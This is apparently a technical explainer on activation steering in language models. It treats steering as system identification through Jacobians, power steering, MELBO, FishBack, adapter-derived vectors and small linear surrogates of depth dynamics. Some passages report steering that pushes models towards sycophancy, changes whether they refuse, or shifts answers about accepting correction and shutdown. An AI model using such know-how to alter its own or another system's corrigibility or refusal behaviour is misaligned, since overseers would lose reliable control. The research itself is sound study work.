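# Modelling a Neural Network's Internals Before Steering Them

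## What it means to identify a network before steering it

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its trained weights unchanged. Researchers use it mostly on large language models, for example to make their answers more truthful or less toxic, or to make them refuse more or fewer requests. It takes little compute because it needs no retraining.

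Most people steer a network without a model of how it will respond. They choose a direction, steer along it, and look at the output. An alternative from system identification, a branch of control engineering, is to build a simpler model of the system from measured responses, check that model, and only then plan the intervention. Here, the real system is the *network* and the simpler model is a *surrogate*.

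### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

Every layer contains two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current position. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network of the older kind) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received, and neither replaces it. If x is the vector at one position when it enters a layer, the update has this form, which Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write out in full:

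x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x (for the next layer) = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size, and attention also uses the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, a decoding step turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The network picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and starts again.

The running vector x is the residual stream. Its additive form makes steering possible, since anything a researcher adds at layer 10 carries on to layer 11 and beyond. It also makes the result hard to predict, because each later attention and MLP block takes the altered stream as input and produces a different output. The last layer receives the original addition plus all of these changes, which may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else.

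### Steering by trial

Researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference in means. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to five behaviours, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For sycophancy, each question has two possible answers, one sycophantic and one not. The researcher runs the network on each question once with each answer filled in, and records the residual stream at the answer letter. The steering vector v is the average activation for the sycophantic answers minus the average for the other answers. In later runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv, using a positive α to push the network towards sycophancy or a negative α to push it away.

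The layer and the strength α must still be chosen, and there is little theory to guide either choice. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that the right layer is rarely known in advance, so a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when another layer would work well. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of α as still largely heuristic.

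Researchers therefore search for the layer and strength to use. Hundia and colleagues' full sweep covers 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour. The best layer differs enough between behaviours and models that each new combination needs its own sweep. On questions about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the search raised steering accuracy in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT from 24% to 98%. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searches in stages. He first tests every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1, then tests nine layers around the most responsive one with coefficients from −2 to 2, and finally chooses among those coefficients to limit the damage to general question-answering.

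α alone doesn't show how large a push is relative to the activations, because the residual stream's length varies between layers and models. Raj therefore also reports relative strength, the length of the push divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses nearly the same unit, the fraction of each token's own activation length, and sweeps it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

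The main result of Hundia and colleagues is a way to shorten sweeps using d′, which measures how cleanly the two sets of training activations separate along the steering vector, relative to their spread. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best available improvement, with 15 runs instead of 110. Any surrogate has to compete with this shortcut, since d′ can be computed from the activations already used to make the steering vector. But d′ describes only the activations at the layer where the steering vector is added, not what later layers do with it, so it cannot predict how strong the push must be or what else it will change.

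### The control engineer's procedure

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, make this complaint about most existing methods: they ignore how a push propagates from layer to layer. Their remedy comes from control engineering, where building a model before intervening is routine. Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, defines the field as the building of mathematical models of dynamic systems from observed inputs and outputs. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare draws the work as a loop, with a path back to the start for models that fail their check. Carried over to a network, and extended to the intervention itself, the steps are these:

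1. Excite the system. An engineer varies the voltage on a heater; a researcher adds small vectors to the residual stream.
2. Record the responses, such as the change in the activations some layers later or in the score of an output token.
3. Fit a model. This means choosing a class of models as well as the numbers in it. Ljung's illustration is a tank of water with an immersion heater. No linear model from voltage to temperature will work, but one from the square of the voltage may, because power is what heats the water.
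4. Validate the model on fresh inputs, and go back if it fails.
5. Design the intervention on the model.
6. Apply the intervention to the real system and measure what happens.

Unlike a boiler, a neural network can be rerun from the same state as often as needed, and the researcher has every weight. But an exact run shows only what one intervention does on one prompt. To steer the network, the researcher has to find an intervention that will produce a wanted change, and there are far too many to try. A linear surrogate often makes it possible to calculate the intervention with a formula, whereas optimizing over the exact network is slower or intractable, according to Skifstad and colleagues. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) compute the intervention on a small linear surrogate and then test it on the full network, a procedure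 they call "design-then-validate". They use separate prompts for finding the steering directions, fitting the surrogate and measuring the effects of real interventions.

Testing a model on separate data matters because a flexible model can fit almost anything. For an ordinary least-squares fit with d adjustable numbers and N data points, Ljung gives the expected squared error on new data as roughly (1 + 2d/N) times the error on the old data. With 20 adjustable numbers and 100 data points, the error on new data would be about 40% larger. This estimate assumes that the new data resemble the old, so it can't be relied on for inputs of a different kind.

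A surrogate's form also depends on the inputs used to fit it. Ljung's example is the system y = u + 0.01u³, which has no memory and is very nearly a straight line. Yet for one input signal, the best linear fit is a model with memory that responds enormously to slow changes, rather than the y = u left by dropping the cubic term. If the fit is always an approximation, one has to decide where it should be good. Hjalmarsson (2009) argues that an identification experiment should reveal the properties that matter for the application, and may leave the others hidden. In steering, the application is a push on the activations, so the property that matters is how the network responds to pushes, and an experiment without them may not reveal it.

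### A precedent in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists had already followed much of this procedure with a living brain as the system and an artificial network as the surrogate. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT used an object-recognition network to control neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes the steps. The team showed the same images to animals and to the network, and used the responses to match each recorded neuron to the network's units, in groups of five to 40 neurons. They then used the network to generate images that should activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and showed those images to the animals. The images did not look like natural objects. On average, the target neurons were about 40% more active than for natural images. In a harder version, the team tried to excite one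 neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and they succeeded for most of the neurons they tested, with little increase in the neighbours' activity.

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes such closed-loop experiments as valuable because they supply causal evidence, whereas earlier comparisons between networks and brains were correlational. The experiments also exposed a weakness in the surrogate, which predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy but responses to the synthetic images with about 54%.

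Ren and Bashivan reanalyzed recordings from that work one neuron at a time in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024). When they based the surrogate on a standard image-recognition network, its predictions for natural images correlated above 0.6 with the measured responses at 85% of the recording sites. For synthetic images, only 38% of sites reached that level, and 40% fell below 0.4. Fitting the surrogate to the synthetic images instead improved its predictions for those images but left it almost unable to predict responses to natural ones.

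So a surrogate can be good enough to find a strong push and still predict the strength of the response poorly. That may be tolerable when the aim is to excite a neuron as much as possible, but it is less so in a language model, where a push somewhat beyond the useful range can ruin the text. The problem became clear only with the designed images, and good accuracy on natural images gave little sign of it.

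### Two units that always agree

A small example shows how a surrogate can fit perfectly and still fail. Suppose a network has two internal units, h₁ and h₂, which carry the same value x on every input the network has been given, and its output on those inputs is 2x. One surrogate computes the output as 2h₁, and another as h₁ + h₂. Both match every recorded output exactly.

If we now add 1 to the first unit and leave the second unchanged, the surrogate 2h₁ predicts that the output will rise by 2, while h₁ + h₂ predicts a rise of 1. Any formula ah₁ + bh₂ with a + b = 2 also fits the data, and it predicts a rise of a, which could be zero or negative. More ordinary inputs, including a fresh validation set, can't distinguish these formulas, because h₁ = h₂ on all of them. Making the change once in the real network is enough to determine both coefficients. If the output rises by 1, then a = 1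 and b = 1.

Some pushes have predictable effects even without that experiment. Adding 1 to both units raises the output by 2 under every candidate, because the units remain equal. A difference-in-means vector would also keep them equal here, because both averages have equal entries for the two units, and so does their difference. Pushes are risky when they break a pattern that held throughout the data. Turning up one internal feature (a direction or unit that researchers take to stand for a single concept) without changing the features that usually vary with it does this. In a real network, two units are seldom exactly equal, but if they nearly always are, ordinary data provide only weak evidence about their separate effects.

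A surrogate for steering therefore has to predict how the network responds to pushes; matching its ordinary outputs is not enough. A suitable test applies pushes that were not used to fit the surrogate and compares the network's response with the surrogate's prediction. The comparison often uses the gain, which is the change in a chosen output per unit of push at a given layer. A successful test supports using the surrogate only for the layers, directions, strengths and prompts tested, or for ones much like them.

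Several kinds of surrogate could be put to this test. The Jacobian at one prompt is a matrix of derivatives that describes how very small changes in one set of activations alter a later set. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, take steering vectors directly from such a matrix. Small linear models, such as the one Nettasinghe and Joseph fit, compress each layer's response into a few dozen numbers. An averaged Jacobian combines the matrices from many prompts into one map to use across prompts. Transcoders are wide networks, with few units active at a time, that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. A replacement model is the original network with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. An attribution graph maps how the active features of a replacement model influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

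## Linearizing the network around one prompt

A Jacobian relates small changes at one layer, the source, to changes at a later layer, the target. The network's weights and a single prompt determine it, so it needs no fitting, and ordinary machine-learning software can calculate with it.

Let h be the residual stream at the source layer and F(h) the activations that the following layers compute from it at the target layer. The entry of the Jacobian J in row i and column j is

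J_ij = ∂F_i / ∂h_j

This is the change in the i-th target number per unit of change in the j-th source number. For a push δ, the first-order approximation is

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

The linear approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the push or faster, so halving an already small push cuts the error to about a quarter. With 4,096 numbers in each vector, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian J has almost 17 million entries for one source position and one target position.

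Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is I + B, where the identity matrix I passes the push on unchanged and the matrix B describes the response of the attention and MLP blocks. The Jacobian across three layers is the product (I + B₃)(I + B₂)(I + B₁), and a push can grow or shrink as it passes through. Every B depends on the activations, so the Jacobian changes with the prompt.

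Suppose that a network has only two numbers at each layer and that its Jacobian on some prompt is

J = [ 3 0 ]
  [ 4 5 ]

A push of 1 on the first number changes the target by (3, 4), which has length 5. A push of 1 on the second number changes it by (0, 5), also of length 5. If we split the push equally, as (0.71, 0.71), its length is still 1, but the response is (2.12, 6.36), with length 6.71, because both parts raise the second target number. With opposite signs, (0.71, −0.71), their effects on the second target number largely cancel, and the response has length 2.24. The network is three times as sensitive to the equal push as to the one with opposite signs, although pushing either number alone gives a response of the same length.

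### A matrix that reproduces the output exactly

J predicts changes in F(h), but multiplying J by h does not generally give F(h) itself. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, constructs a different matrix that does reproduce the output. Most operations in a modern transformer have the form A(x)·x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input x. In attention, for example, A(x) contains the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes. Golden runs the network on a text and differentiates with every A(x) held constant at its value from that run. The resulting "detached" Jacobian consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the network's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, on models as large as Qwen 3 14B.

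The Swish function, which some MLP blocks use, shows how the two kinds of Jacobian differ. It multiplies a number x by a gate, sigmoid(x), which lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. The detached derivative treats the gate as constant, so it equals 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. The true derivative is 1.091, because raising x also opens the gate further. Multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which doesn't match the output. But the true derivative correctly predicts that raising x from 2 to 2.1 increases the output by 0.109, whereas the detached derivative predicts an increase of 0.088.

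A starker example is a normalization layer that divides each vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The detached Jacobian freezes the divisor at 5, which reproduces this output. If the input becomes 10% longer, the real output stays at (0.6, 0.8) because the layer removes any change in length, but the detached Jacobian predicts (0.66, 0.88).

Steering changes the gates, the divisors and the attention weights, but the detached Jacobian holds them all fixed. Its tiny reconstruction error is therefore not evidence of how the network will respond to steering, as with the surrogates of the two-unit network. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the first version of Golden's work, explains that the detached matrix is accurate at the chosen input but not in the neighbourhood around it, and the later version replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise" linear.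 Golden has also used the detached matrices of single layers to insert concepts into unrelated text, so they can supply usable directions, though they don't predict how far the output will move.

### Finding the most sensitive directions

The singular value decomposition finds the most and least sensitive directions of a matrix of any size. It describes J by pairs of directions: a push of length 1 along the right singular vector v₁ produces a response of length σ₁, the first singular value, along the left singular vector u₁, and so on for v₂, v₃ and the rest. The right singular vectors are perpendicular to one another. Any push v of length 1 is a mixture c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … whose squared coefficients add up to 1, and the squared length of its response is

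‖Jv‖² = c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + …

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values. It is largest when all the weight is on the largest one, so the target layer responds most to the direction v₁, the right singular vector with the largest singular value. In the example, v₁ is (0.71, 0.71) with σ₁ = 6.71, and v₂ is (0.71, −0.71) with σ₂ = 2.24.

Computing J in full by backpropagation would take a backward pass for each of its 4,096 rows. Power iteration finds v₁ without forming the matrix, using two kinds of product. The Jacobian-vector product Jv is the response to a tiny push along v. One can estimate it by running the later layers once with the push and once with its opposite, then dividing the difference in the results by the distance between the two pushes. A single backward pass computes the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu, which measures how strongly each source number affects the target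 activations along a chosen direction u.

The procedure starts from a random v, computes Jv and then Jᵀ(Jv), rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the coefficient of v₁ by σ₁² and that of v₂ by σ₂², so the component along v₁, the most sensitive direction, soon outgrows the others. Starting from (1, 0) in the example, the first round gives (25, 20), which rescales to (0.78, 0.62). The second round gives (0.72, 0.70) after rescaling, which is within one degree of v₁.

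Ayyub and Strand call steering along these vectors "power steering". They iterate on a block of vectors at once and recover the leading ones in roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers, which is few enough to try every source layer with every target layer. For Qwen3-8B, finding 12 vectors for each pair on one prompt took about half an hour on eight A100 processors. Beyond about the fifth vector, the singular values are so close that the iteration separates the directions poorly, and the individual vectors become noisy.

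### What the linearization costs

A singular vector is the most effective direction only for a very small push. The 2024 post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced MELBO, a method that searches with the push at full size. It fixes the length R of the steering vector and uses gradient ascent to maximize the change at the target layer, rerunning the real network at each step. For most of the post's examples, an intermediate R gave varied but fluent text. Random vectors of that length usually only rephrased the original answer, which suggests that the search had found directions the later layers use.

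If R is very small, the change at the target is close to R‖Jv‖, so the best direction in the simplest version of MELBO is the top singular vector of J. At larger R, MELBO takes the network's curvature into account and power steering does not, so comparing the two shows roughly what the linearization leaves out.

Ayyub and Strand tested power steering, MELBO, and contrastive vectors computed from pairs of opposed examples on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's sets of questions about risks from advanced AI. Power steering came close to MELBO when they compared the scores of the two possible answers at the first token, but MELBO had a modest advantage when a language model judged whole sampled answers. Both steered more strongly than the contrastive vectors.

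The stronger effect had a drawback. In a smaller comparison on the same network, with questions about accepting correction and shutdown, MELBO and power steering often stopped the network from giving a clear answer when the push was large. The contrastive vector never did so at any strength tested. All the methods moved the typical answer but left the answers to many individual questions on the wrong side.

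J also doesn't indicate which behaviour a sensitive direction will change. In that comparison, each of the two methods supplied 12 vectors, and the experimenter chose among them by looking at their effects on the real network's answers. The surrogate had narrowed thousands of dimensions to a dozen candidates, but the winning power steering vector ranked only ninth among them by singular value.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small network without instruction training, received arithmetic problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" after some worked examples. It copied the format of the examples and guessed, getting about 6% right. A search over 378 pairs of layers found a power steering vector that raised accuracy to 90% by making the network write out its steps. The network could already multiply with 97.5% accuracy when asked directly, so the vector didn't teach it to multiply. The original MELBO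 vector had raised accuracy on a similar task from 11% to 63% in an older Qwen model of about the same size.

The same vector, derived from one prompt, also worked on related problems. It raised accuracy from 6% to 85% on problems with three variables and from 11% to 84% on chains of operations. On harder word problems, however, it lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%. A second vector, which did slightly better on most of the variable problems, lowered it to 54%. The steering strength was fixed at a value tuned for the variable problems, so weaker steering might have done less damage.

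In tests of the full map of Qwen3-8B, sensitivity and behaviour were only loosely connected. The experimenter steered the real network with each vector and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. This measurement was useful for filtering vectors but predicted behaviour poorly. A large shift sometimes meant only different formatting, or one nonsensical token followed by nearly the original answer. Lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes shifted the probabilities more than the top one. Effects were clearest on prompts where the network was close to giving either of two responses, and some vectors changed whether it refused a request. On stories and code, the vectors mostly changed the style.

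The singular vectors don't determine the sign or strength of the push. J responds equally strongly to v and −v, but the network's behaviour may change under only one of them, and the map tested only one sign per vector. A fixed push of length 10 made the text incoherent when added at early layers and had little effect at late ones. The outputs of the MLP blocks in Qwen3-8B have lengths of roughly 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. Setting the push to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream at each layer largely fixed both problems. A push of that size is far from infinitesimal, so J supplied the direction but did not reliably predict the size of the response.

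The singular vectors may also miss what the network uses because its features may not be perpendicular to each other. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up to the MELBO post, points out that the vectors are certain to recover the features only if both the features' input directions and their effects are perpendicular. The 2 by 2 example breaks this condition. If its two coordinates are the true features, their effects are (3, 4) and (0, 5), which are not perpendicular, and the top singular vector is an equal mixture of both features. In the follow-up's experiments, vectors from the exact Jacobian transferred less well to new prompts than vectors from fits that included second and higher derivatives. Even a rough version of the Jacobian, computed from 32 random combinations of the target activations, did better than the exact one.

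The same post sets the length of its pushes by comparing the real response to random pushes with the response that J predicts. It increases the length until the gap, which is the nonlinear part of the response, reaches a set threshold. The reasoning is that networks do their meaningful computation where this part is no longer negligible. If so, useful steering tends to begin about where the Jacobian starts to lose accuracy.

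### Steering one thing and sparing the rest

Most users want a particular change with as few side effects as possible. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian to calculate a push for this. Its concepts are verb endings, such as the change from "run" to "runs". A direction β in the final layer represents the concept, and q = Jᵀβ is the corresponding direction in the layer being steered. A push δ in that layer changes the concept score by about qᵀδ.

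They then need a measure of disturbance. For small pushes, the KL divergence between the network's next-token probabilities before and after steering is approximately

½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

H, the Fisher information, describes how sharply the token probabilities respond to changes in the final vector. Among all pushes that change the concept score by a chosen amount ρ, the one with the smallest disturbance is

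δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

In the 2 by 2 network, suppose the concept is the first output and changes in both outputs count equally, so H is the identity matrix. Steering along q to raise the first output by 3 takes the push (1, 0), which also raises the second output by 4. The formula gives the push (1, −0.8), which still raises the first output by 3 but leaves the second unchanged, because the −0.8 cancels the side effect. In a real network, G is nearly singular because many directions hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G before inverting it.

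They compared methods only at the same amount of concept change, so that a weak push couldn't score well merely because it did little. On GPT-2 Small, where they could compute everything exactly, five other steering methods typically had 1.4 to 6.5 times the off-target divergence of FishBack. At early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they had 1.8 to 3.6 times as much. Steering along q without the correction from G gave 1.3 times the divergence on GPT-2 Small and about 1.8 and 2.5 times on the larger networks, so the metric accounts for much of the benefit. About three quarters of the way through the larger networks, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

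Each comparison included only cases where both methods reached the target, and on Qwen3-8B FishBack reached 68% to 75% of its targets. The test covers only a single next token and three verb endings. It is good evidence that a Jacobian can reduce side effects on the immediate prediction, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a change such as greater honesty over a whole conversation.

FishBack also shows that a linearization can choose a good direction well beyond the range in which it predicts the amount of change, at least in small synthetic models. Wang and colleagues calculated how long a push can be in these models before the formula for the disturbance becomes unreliable. Their typical pushes were 82 to 1,183 times that length, yet the direction remained almost identical to the best one found by exact calculation, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.997.

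Reaching a target takes up to 30 small steps. On GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues recomputed the exact Jacobian, G, at each step. On the two larger networks, they computed a randomized approximation that kept only 50 directions of G. They did this once, at the starting point, and afterwards updated only H and q. Recomputing the approximation at every step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, which they attribute to errors introduced by re-estimation. This result is a reason to be cautious about noisy updates, but it doesn't show that an old Jacobian is better than an exact current one.

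### Steering vectors from trained adapters

A researcher can also differentiate with respect to something other than the activations. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, begin with LoRA adapters, compact changes to a network's weights that fine-tuning produces. They train one adapter for each behaviour and multiply it by a strength s, where 0 leaves the network as it was and 1 applies the adapter in full. The activations h′ at a layer then depend on the prompt x and on the list of strengths s, and for small strengths

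h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + J_s s

Here J_s is the Jacobian with respect to the strengths. It has one column per adapter, and each column is a steering vector. Adding the columns combines the behaviours.

Taylor's theorem limits the error of this approximation to ½M‖s‖². M is the sum, over all the numbers in the activation vector, of the largest size each one's matrix of second derivatives reaches between strength 0 and strength s. Halving the strengths cuts the bound to a quarter or less. Building adapters whose effects curve less also lowers the bound, and so could improve the vectors. Kunda and colleagues do this with HeRD-Merging, which adds correction terms for combinations of behaviours and penalizes estimates of the second derivatives. Using the full second derivatives would take too much computation.

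J_s still depends on the prompt, but averaging it over many prompts gives fixed vectors. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. Still, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), predictions from averaged Jacobians had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with measured shifts across 19 language models.

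Kunda and colleagues steered three networks at a single layer towards every combination of three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. They used trained classifiers to check the outputs. The requested styles appeared 46.4% of the time with HeRD-Merging, 42.6% with ordinary adapters and 30.3% with the best of five other steering methods. Most of HeRD-Merging's lead over those five methods came from one network, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where it scored 64.7% against 25.4%. On Gemma-4-E2B it scored 32.0% against 31.3%, too close to count as an improvement.

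Applying the merged adapters without turning them into vectors produced the requested styles 79.9% of the time. Linearization accounts for only part of the gap between adapters and vectors, because the adapters changed every layer and the vectors acted at only one. The drop was especially large for analogies, from 74.8% to 19.8%. First-order steering also requires fine-tuning an adapter for each behaviour beforehand, so it loses much of the efficiency that makes steering attractive.

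## Small linear models that predict where a push will work

The methods in the last section mostly look for a direction to push in at one layer. A researcher who already has a direction for a concept at every layer still has to decide how hard to push at each one. Nettasinghe and Joseph address this with perhaps the most literal use of system identification on a language model. They derive a small linear model of how a push travels through the layers, use it to predict which layers respond most, and calculate the push strengths for all the layers together. They tested it on three sizes of GPT-2, a family of networks that OpenAI released in 2019.

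### Depth as time

An engineer's model of a heated tank predicts the next temperature from the current temperature and the heat applied. In a transformer, depth can take the place of time, because the activations at one layer determine those at the next. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out two weaknesses in this analogy. A network has only 6 to about 100 layers, so results about long-run behaviour don't carry over directly. Each layer also has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step. A linear model can handle this change by using a different matrix for each layer.

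Nettasinghe and Joseph take the last token's residual stream as the state. For each concept, such as toxicity or irony, they compute a difference-in-means direction vₖ at every layer k and scale it to length 1. They then run the network on a prompt and hold the activations at all earlier tokens fixed. This adds no error for the immediate output, because a push at the last token can't change the earlier activations. But the model doesn't cover pushes at every token or the effect of a push on text generated afterwards. Pushes do spread to later positions. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) traced this spread in GPT-2-style networks and found that on a repetitive prompt, the response to a push repeated with the same period as the prompt.

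Let δxₖ be the change in the state just before layer k that earlier pushes have caused, and let uₖ be the size of a new push added there. With Aₖ as the layer's Jacobian on that prompt,

δxₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖ(δxₖ + uₖvₖ)

Nettasinghe and Joseph calculate only the products of Aₖ with chosen directions, if necessary by finite differences with a step of 0.002.

### Reducing 1,280 numbers to 32

In GPT-2-large, the state has 1,280 numbers, so each Aₖ has more than 1.6 million entries. Engineers often replace such a system with a reduced-order model, which keeps only a few directions of the state. Here each layer keeps 32 perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix Pₖ, and the reduced state is rₖ = Pₖᵀδxₖ. The surrogate is then

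rₖ₊₁ ≈ Sₖrₖ + bₖuₖ

where Sₖ = Pₖ₊₁ᵀAₖPₖ is a 32 by 32 matrix and bₖ = Pₖ₊₁ᵀAₖvₖ is the reduced response to a new push.

The first of the 32 directions is always the concept direction. To see why it isn't enough, take a state of two numbers, with the concept as the first, and two layers with these Jacobians:

A₁ = [ 1 0 ]  A₂ = [ 1 3 ]
   [ 2 1 ]     [ 0 1 ]

The first layer turns a push of (1, 0) into (1, 2), and the second turns that into (7, 2), so the concept rises by 7. A surrogate that kept only the concept direction would predict a rise of 1, because it would lose the 2 that the first layer adds in the other direction and the second layer carries back into the concept direction.

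The other 31 directions therefore come from tracing the effect of pushes through later layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph average the response to a concept push over up to 128 prompts, propagate it through the later layers with averaged Jacobians, and add the resulting directions to the basis. This gave a more faithful surrogate than adding random directions did.

A basis of this kind contains the directions that pushes can reach, whether or not those directions affect the output. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) warns that ordinary data may likewise strongly excite a direction that hardly affects the output. Balanced truncation, a standard engineering method, ranks directions by both how easily inputs reach them and how much they affect the output. It also bounds the error, and *Hankel Singular Value Regularization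 for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) uses this bound to decide how far to compress a model. The 32-dimensional surrogate has no such guarantee, so its accuracy has to be measured.

Thirty-two dimensions can be enough because GPT-2-large has only 36 layers, and the surrogate allows one direction of push at each. On a single prompt, those pushes can produce at most 36 independent responses to first order, however complicated the layers are, so a basis of about that size could represent them all. The reduction loses accuracy mainly because every prompt shares a basis built from average responses. More dimensions can capture more of the variation between prompts, and using all 1,280 would lose nothing.

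### Predicted and measured gains

Now let h, which earlier stood for activations, be the list of gains. The predicted gain at layer k is

hₖ = c S_L … Sₖ₊₁ bₖ

where L is the last layer and the row of numbers c reads the concept score from the final reduced state. Plotting hₖ against k gives a gain curve, which shows where a small push moves the score most.

Each prompt has its own surrogate, because the Jacobians change with the prompt. In a toy network in *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), a measure of the strongest route from input to output fell from 0.198 to 0.060 when the input changed. Nettasinghe and Joseph calculate a gain curve for every prompt and average the curves. Averaging the matrices first would give a different answer. Suppose two layers multiply a push by 1 and 3 on one prompt, and by 3 and 1 on another. The total gain is 3 on both prompts, but the averaged layers each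 multiply by 2, for a total of 4.

They measured the real gains by pushing the network by 0.1 in each direction along vₖ, on prompts they hadn't used to build the surrogate. The measured gain is the difference between the two scores, divided by 0.2. They repeated this at every layer for ten two-way classification tasks, including film and product reviews, hate speech and question answering.

They compare the curves mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and measured gains put the layers in the same order. The mean was about 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. The surrogate therefore ranked the largest network's layers almost perfectly in a test with real pushes on new prompts.

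The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gains. If every predicted gain were twice the real one, the order would be unchanged and the correlation would still be 1. A layer can also rank first and have almost no effect. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with a rule that counted a layer as steerable if its effect was at least three times that of a control. Seven layers of a Llama network passed with effects of only about 0.1. None of them passed once a minimum effect size was added, whereas 18 layers of a Gemma network still did.

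Pushing both ways also hides part of the nonlinearity. Suppose a push of size ε changes the score by 2ε + 5ε². A push of +0.1 raises the score by 0.25, and a push of −0.1 lowers it by 0.15. The difference between the two resulting scores, divided by 0.2, is exactly 2, so the gain would look perfectly linear. Someone who applied only the +0.1 push and expected a rise of 0.2 would get 25% more.

### Are larger networks easier to identify?

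The rise from 0.77 to 0.995 is the basis for Nettasinghe and Joseph's claim that larger networks are easier to describe with a small linear model. They suggest that greater width and redundancy make the local response steadier from prompt to prompt, and that larger networks may have cleaner concept directions. They present both ideas as intuitions and don't test them.

The poor result on the smallest network, GPT-2, is probably not due to too small a basis. GPT-2 has only 12 layers, so 32 dimensions are more than enough to represent the average responses to pushes at all of them. Its larger error more likely comes from prompts that differ from the average or from curvature. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the ranking also lowers the correlation more in a small network, by 0.007 with 12 layers and 0.0003 with 36. This effect is far too small to explain the gap, but comparing the gains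 themselves would have been more informative. The trend is also based on only three networks from one old family, the largest of which has fewer than a billion weights.

Other work on transformers gives the claim mixed support. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues) reports an almost perfect linear relationship between the activations of successive layers in several transformer families, with a similarity score of 0.99. But the score fell without the part that each layer passes on unchanged, so much of the linearity comes from the residual stream.

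For large pushes, network size seems to have the opposite effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed the activations just after the first layer from those for one prompt to those for an unrelated prompt. The output often stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Among OLMo and Qwen2 networks with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the jump was sharper in the larger ones. The two results are compatible, since a larger network can respond more regularly to tiny pushes and more abruptly to big ones. The push sizes relevant to steering lie somewhere between 0.1 and a complete change of prompt.

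### Spreading a push over the layers

If the surrogate is right, pushes of u₁, u₂ and so on change the final score by h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + …, the product h·u. Many combinations reach the same target. Nettasinghe and Joseph choose the one with the least energy, defined as the sum of the squared pushes:

u = (target / ‖h‖²) h

Each layer gets a push proportional to its gain. Any other plan that reaches the target is this one plus a part perpendicular to h, which adds energy without changing the score.

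For three layers with gains of 0, 1 and 5 and a target of 2.6, ‖h‖² is 26, so the optimal plan is (0, 0.1, 0.5), with an energy of 0.26. Pushing equally at every layer requires a push of 0.433 at each, with an energy of 0.56, more than twice as much. Pushing only at the third layer requires a push of 0.52, with an energy of 0.27, which is close to the optimum.

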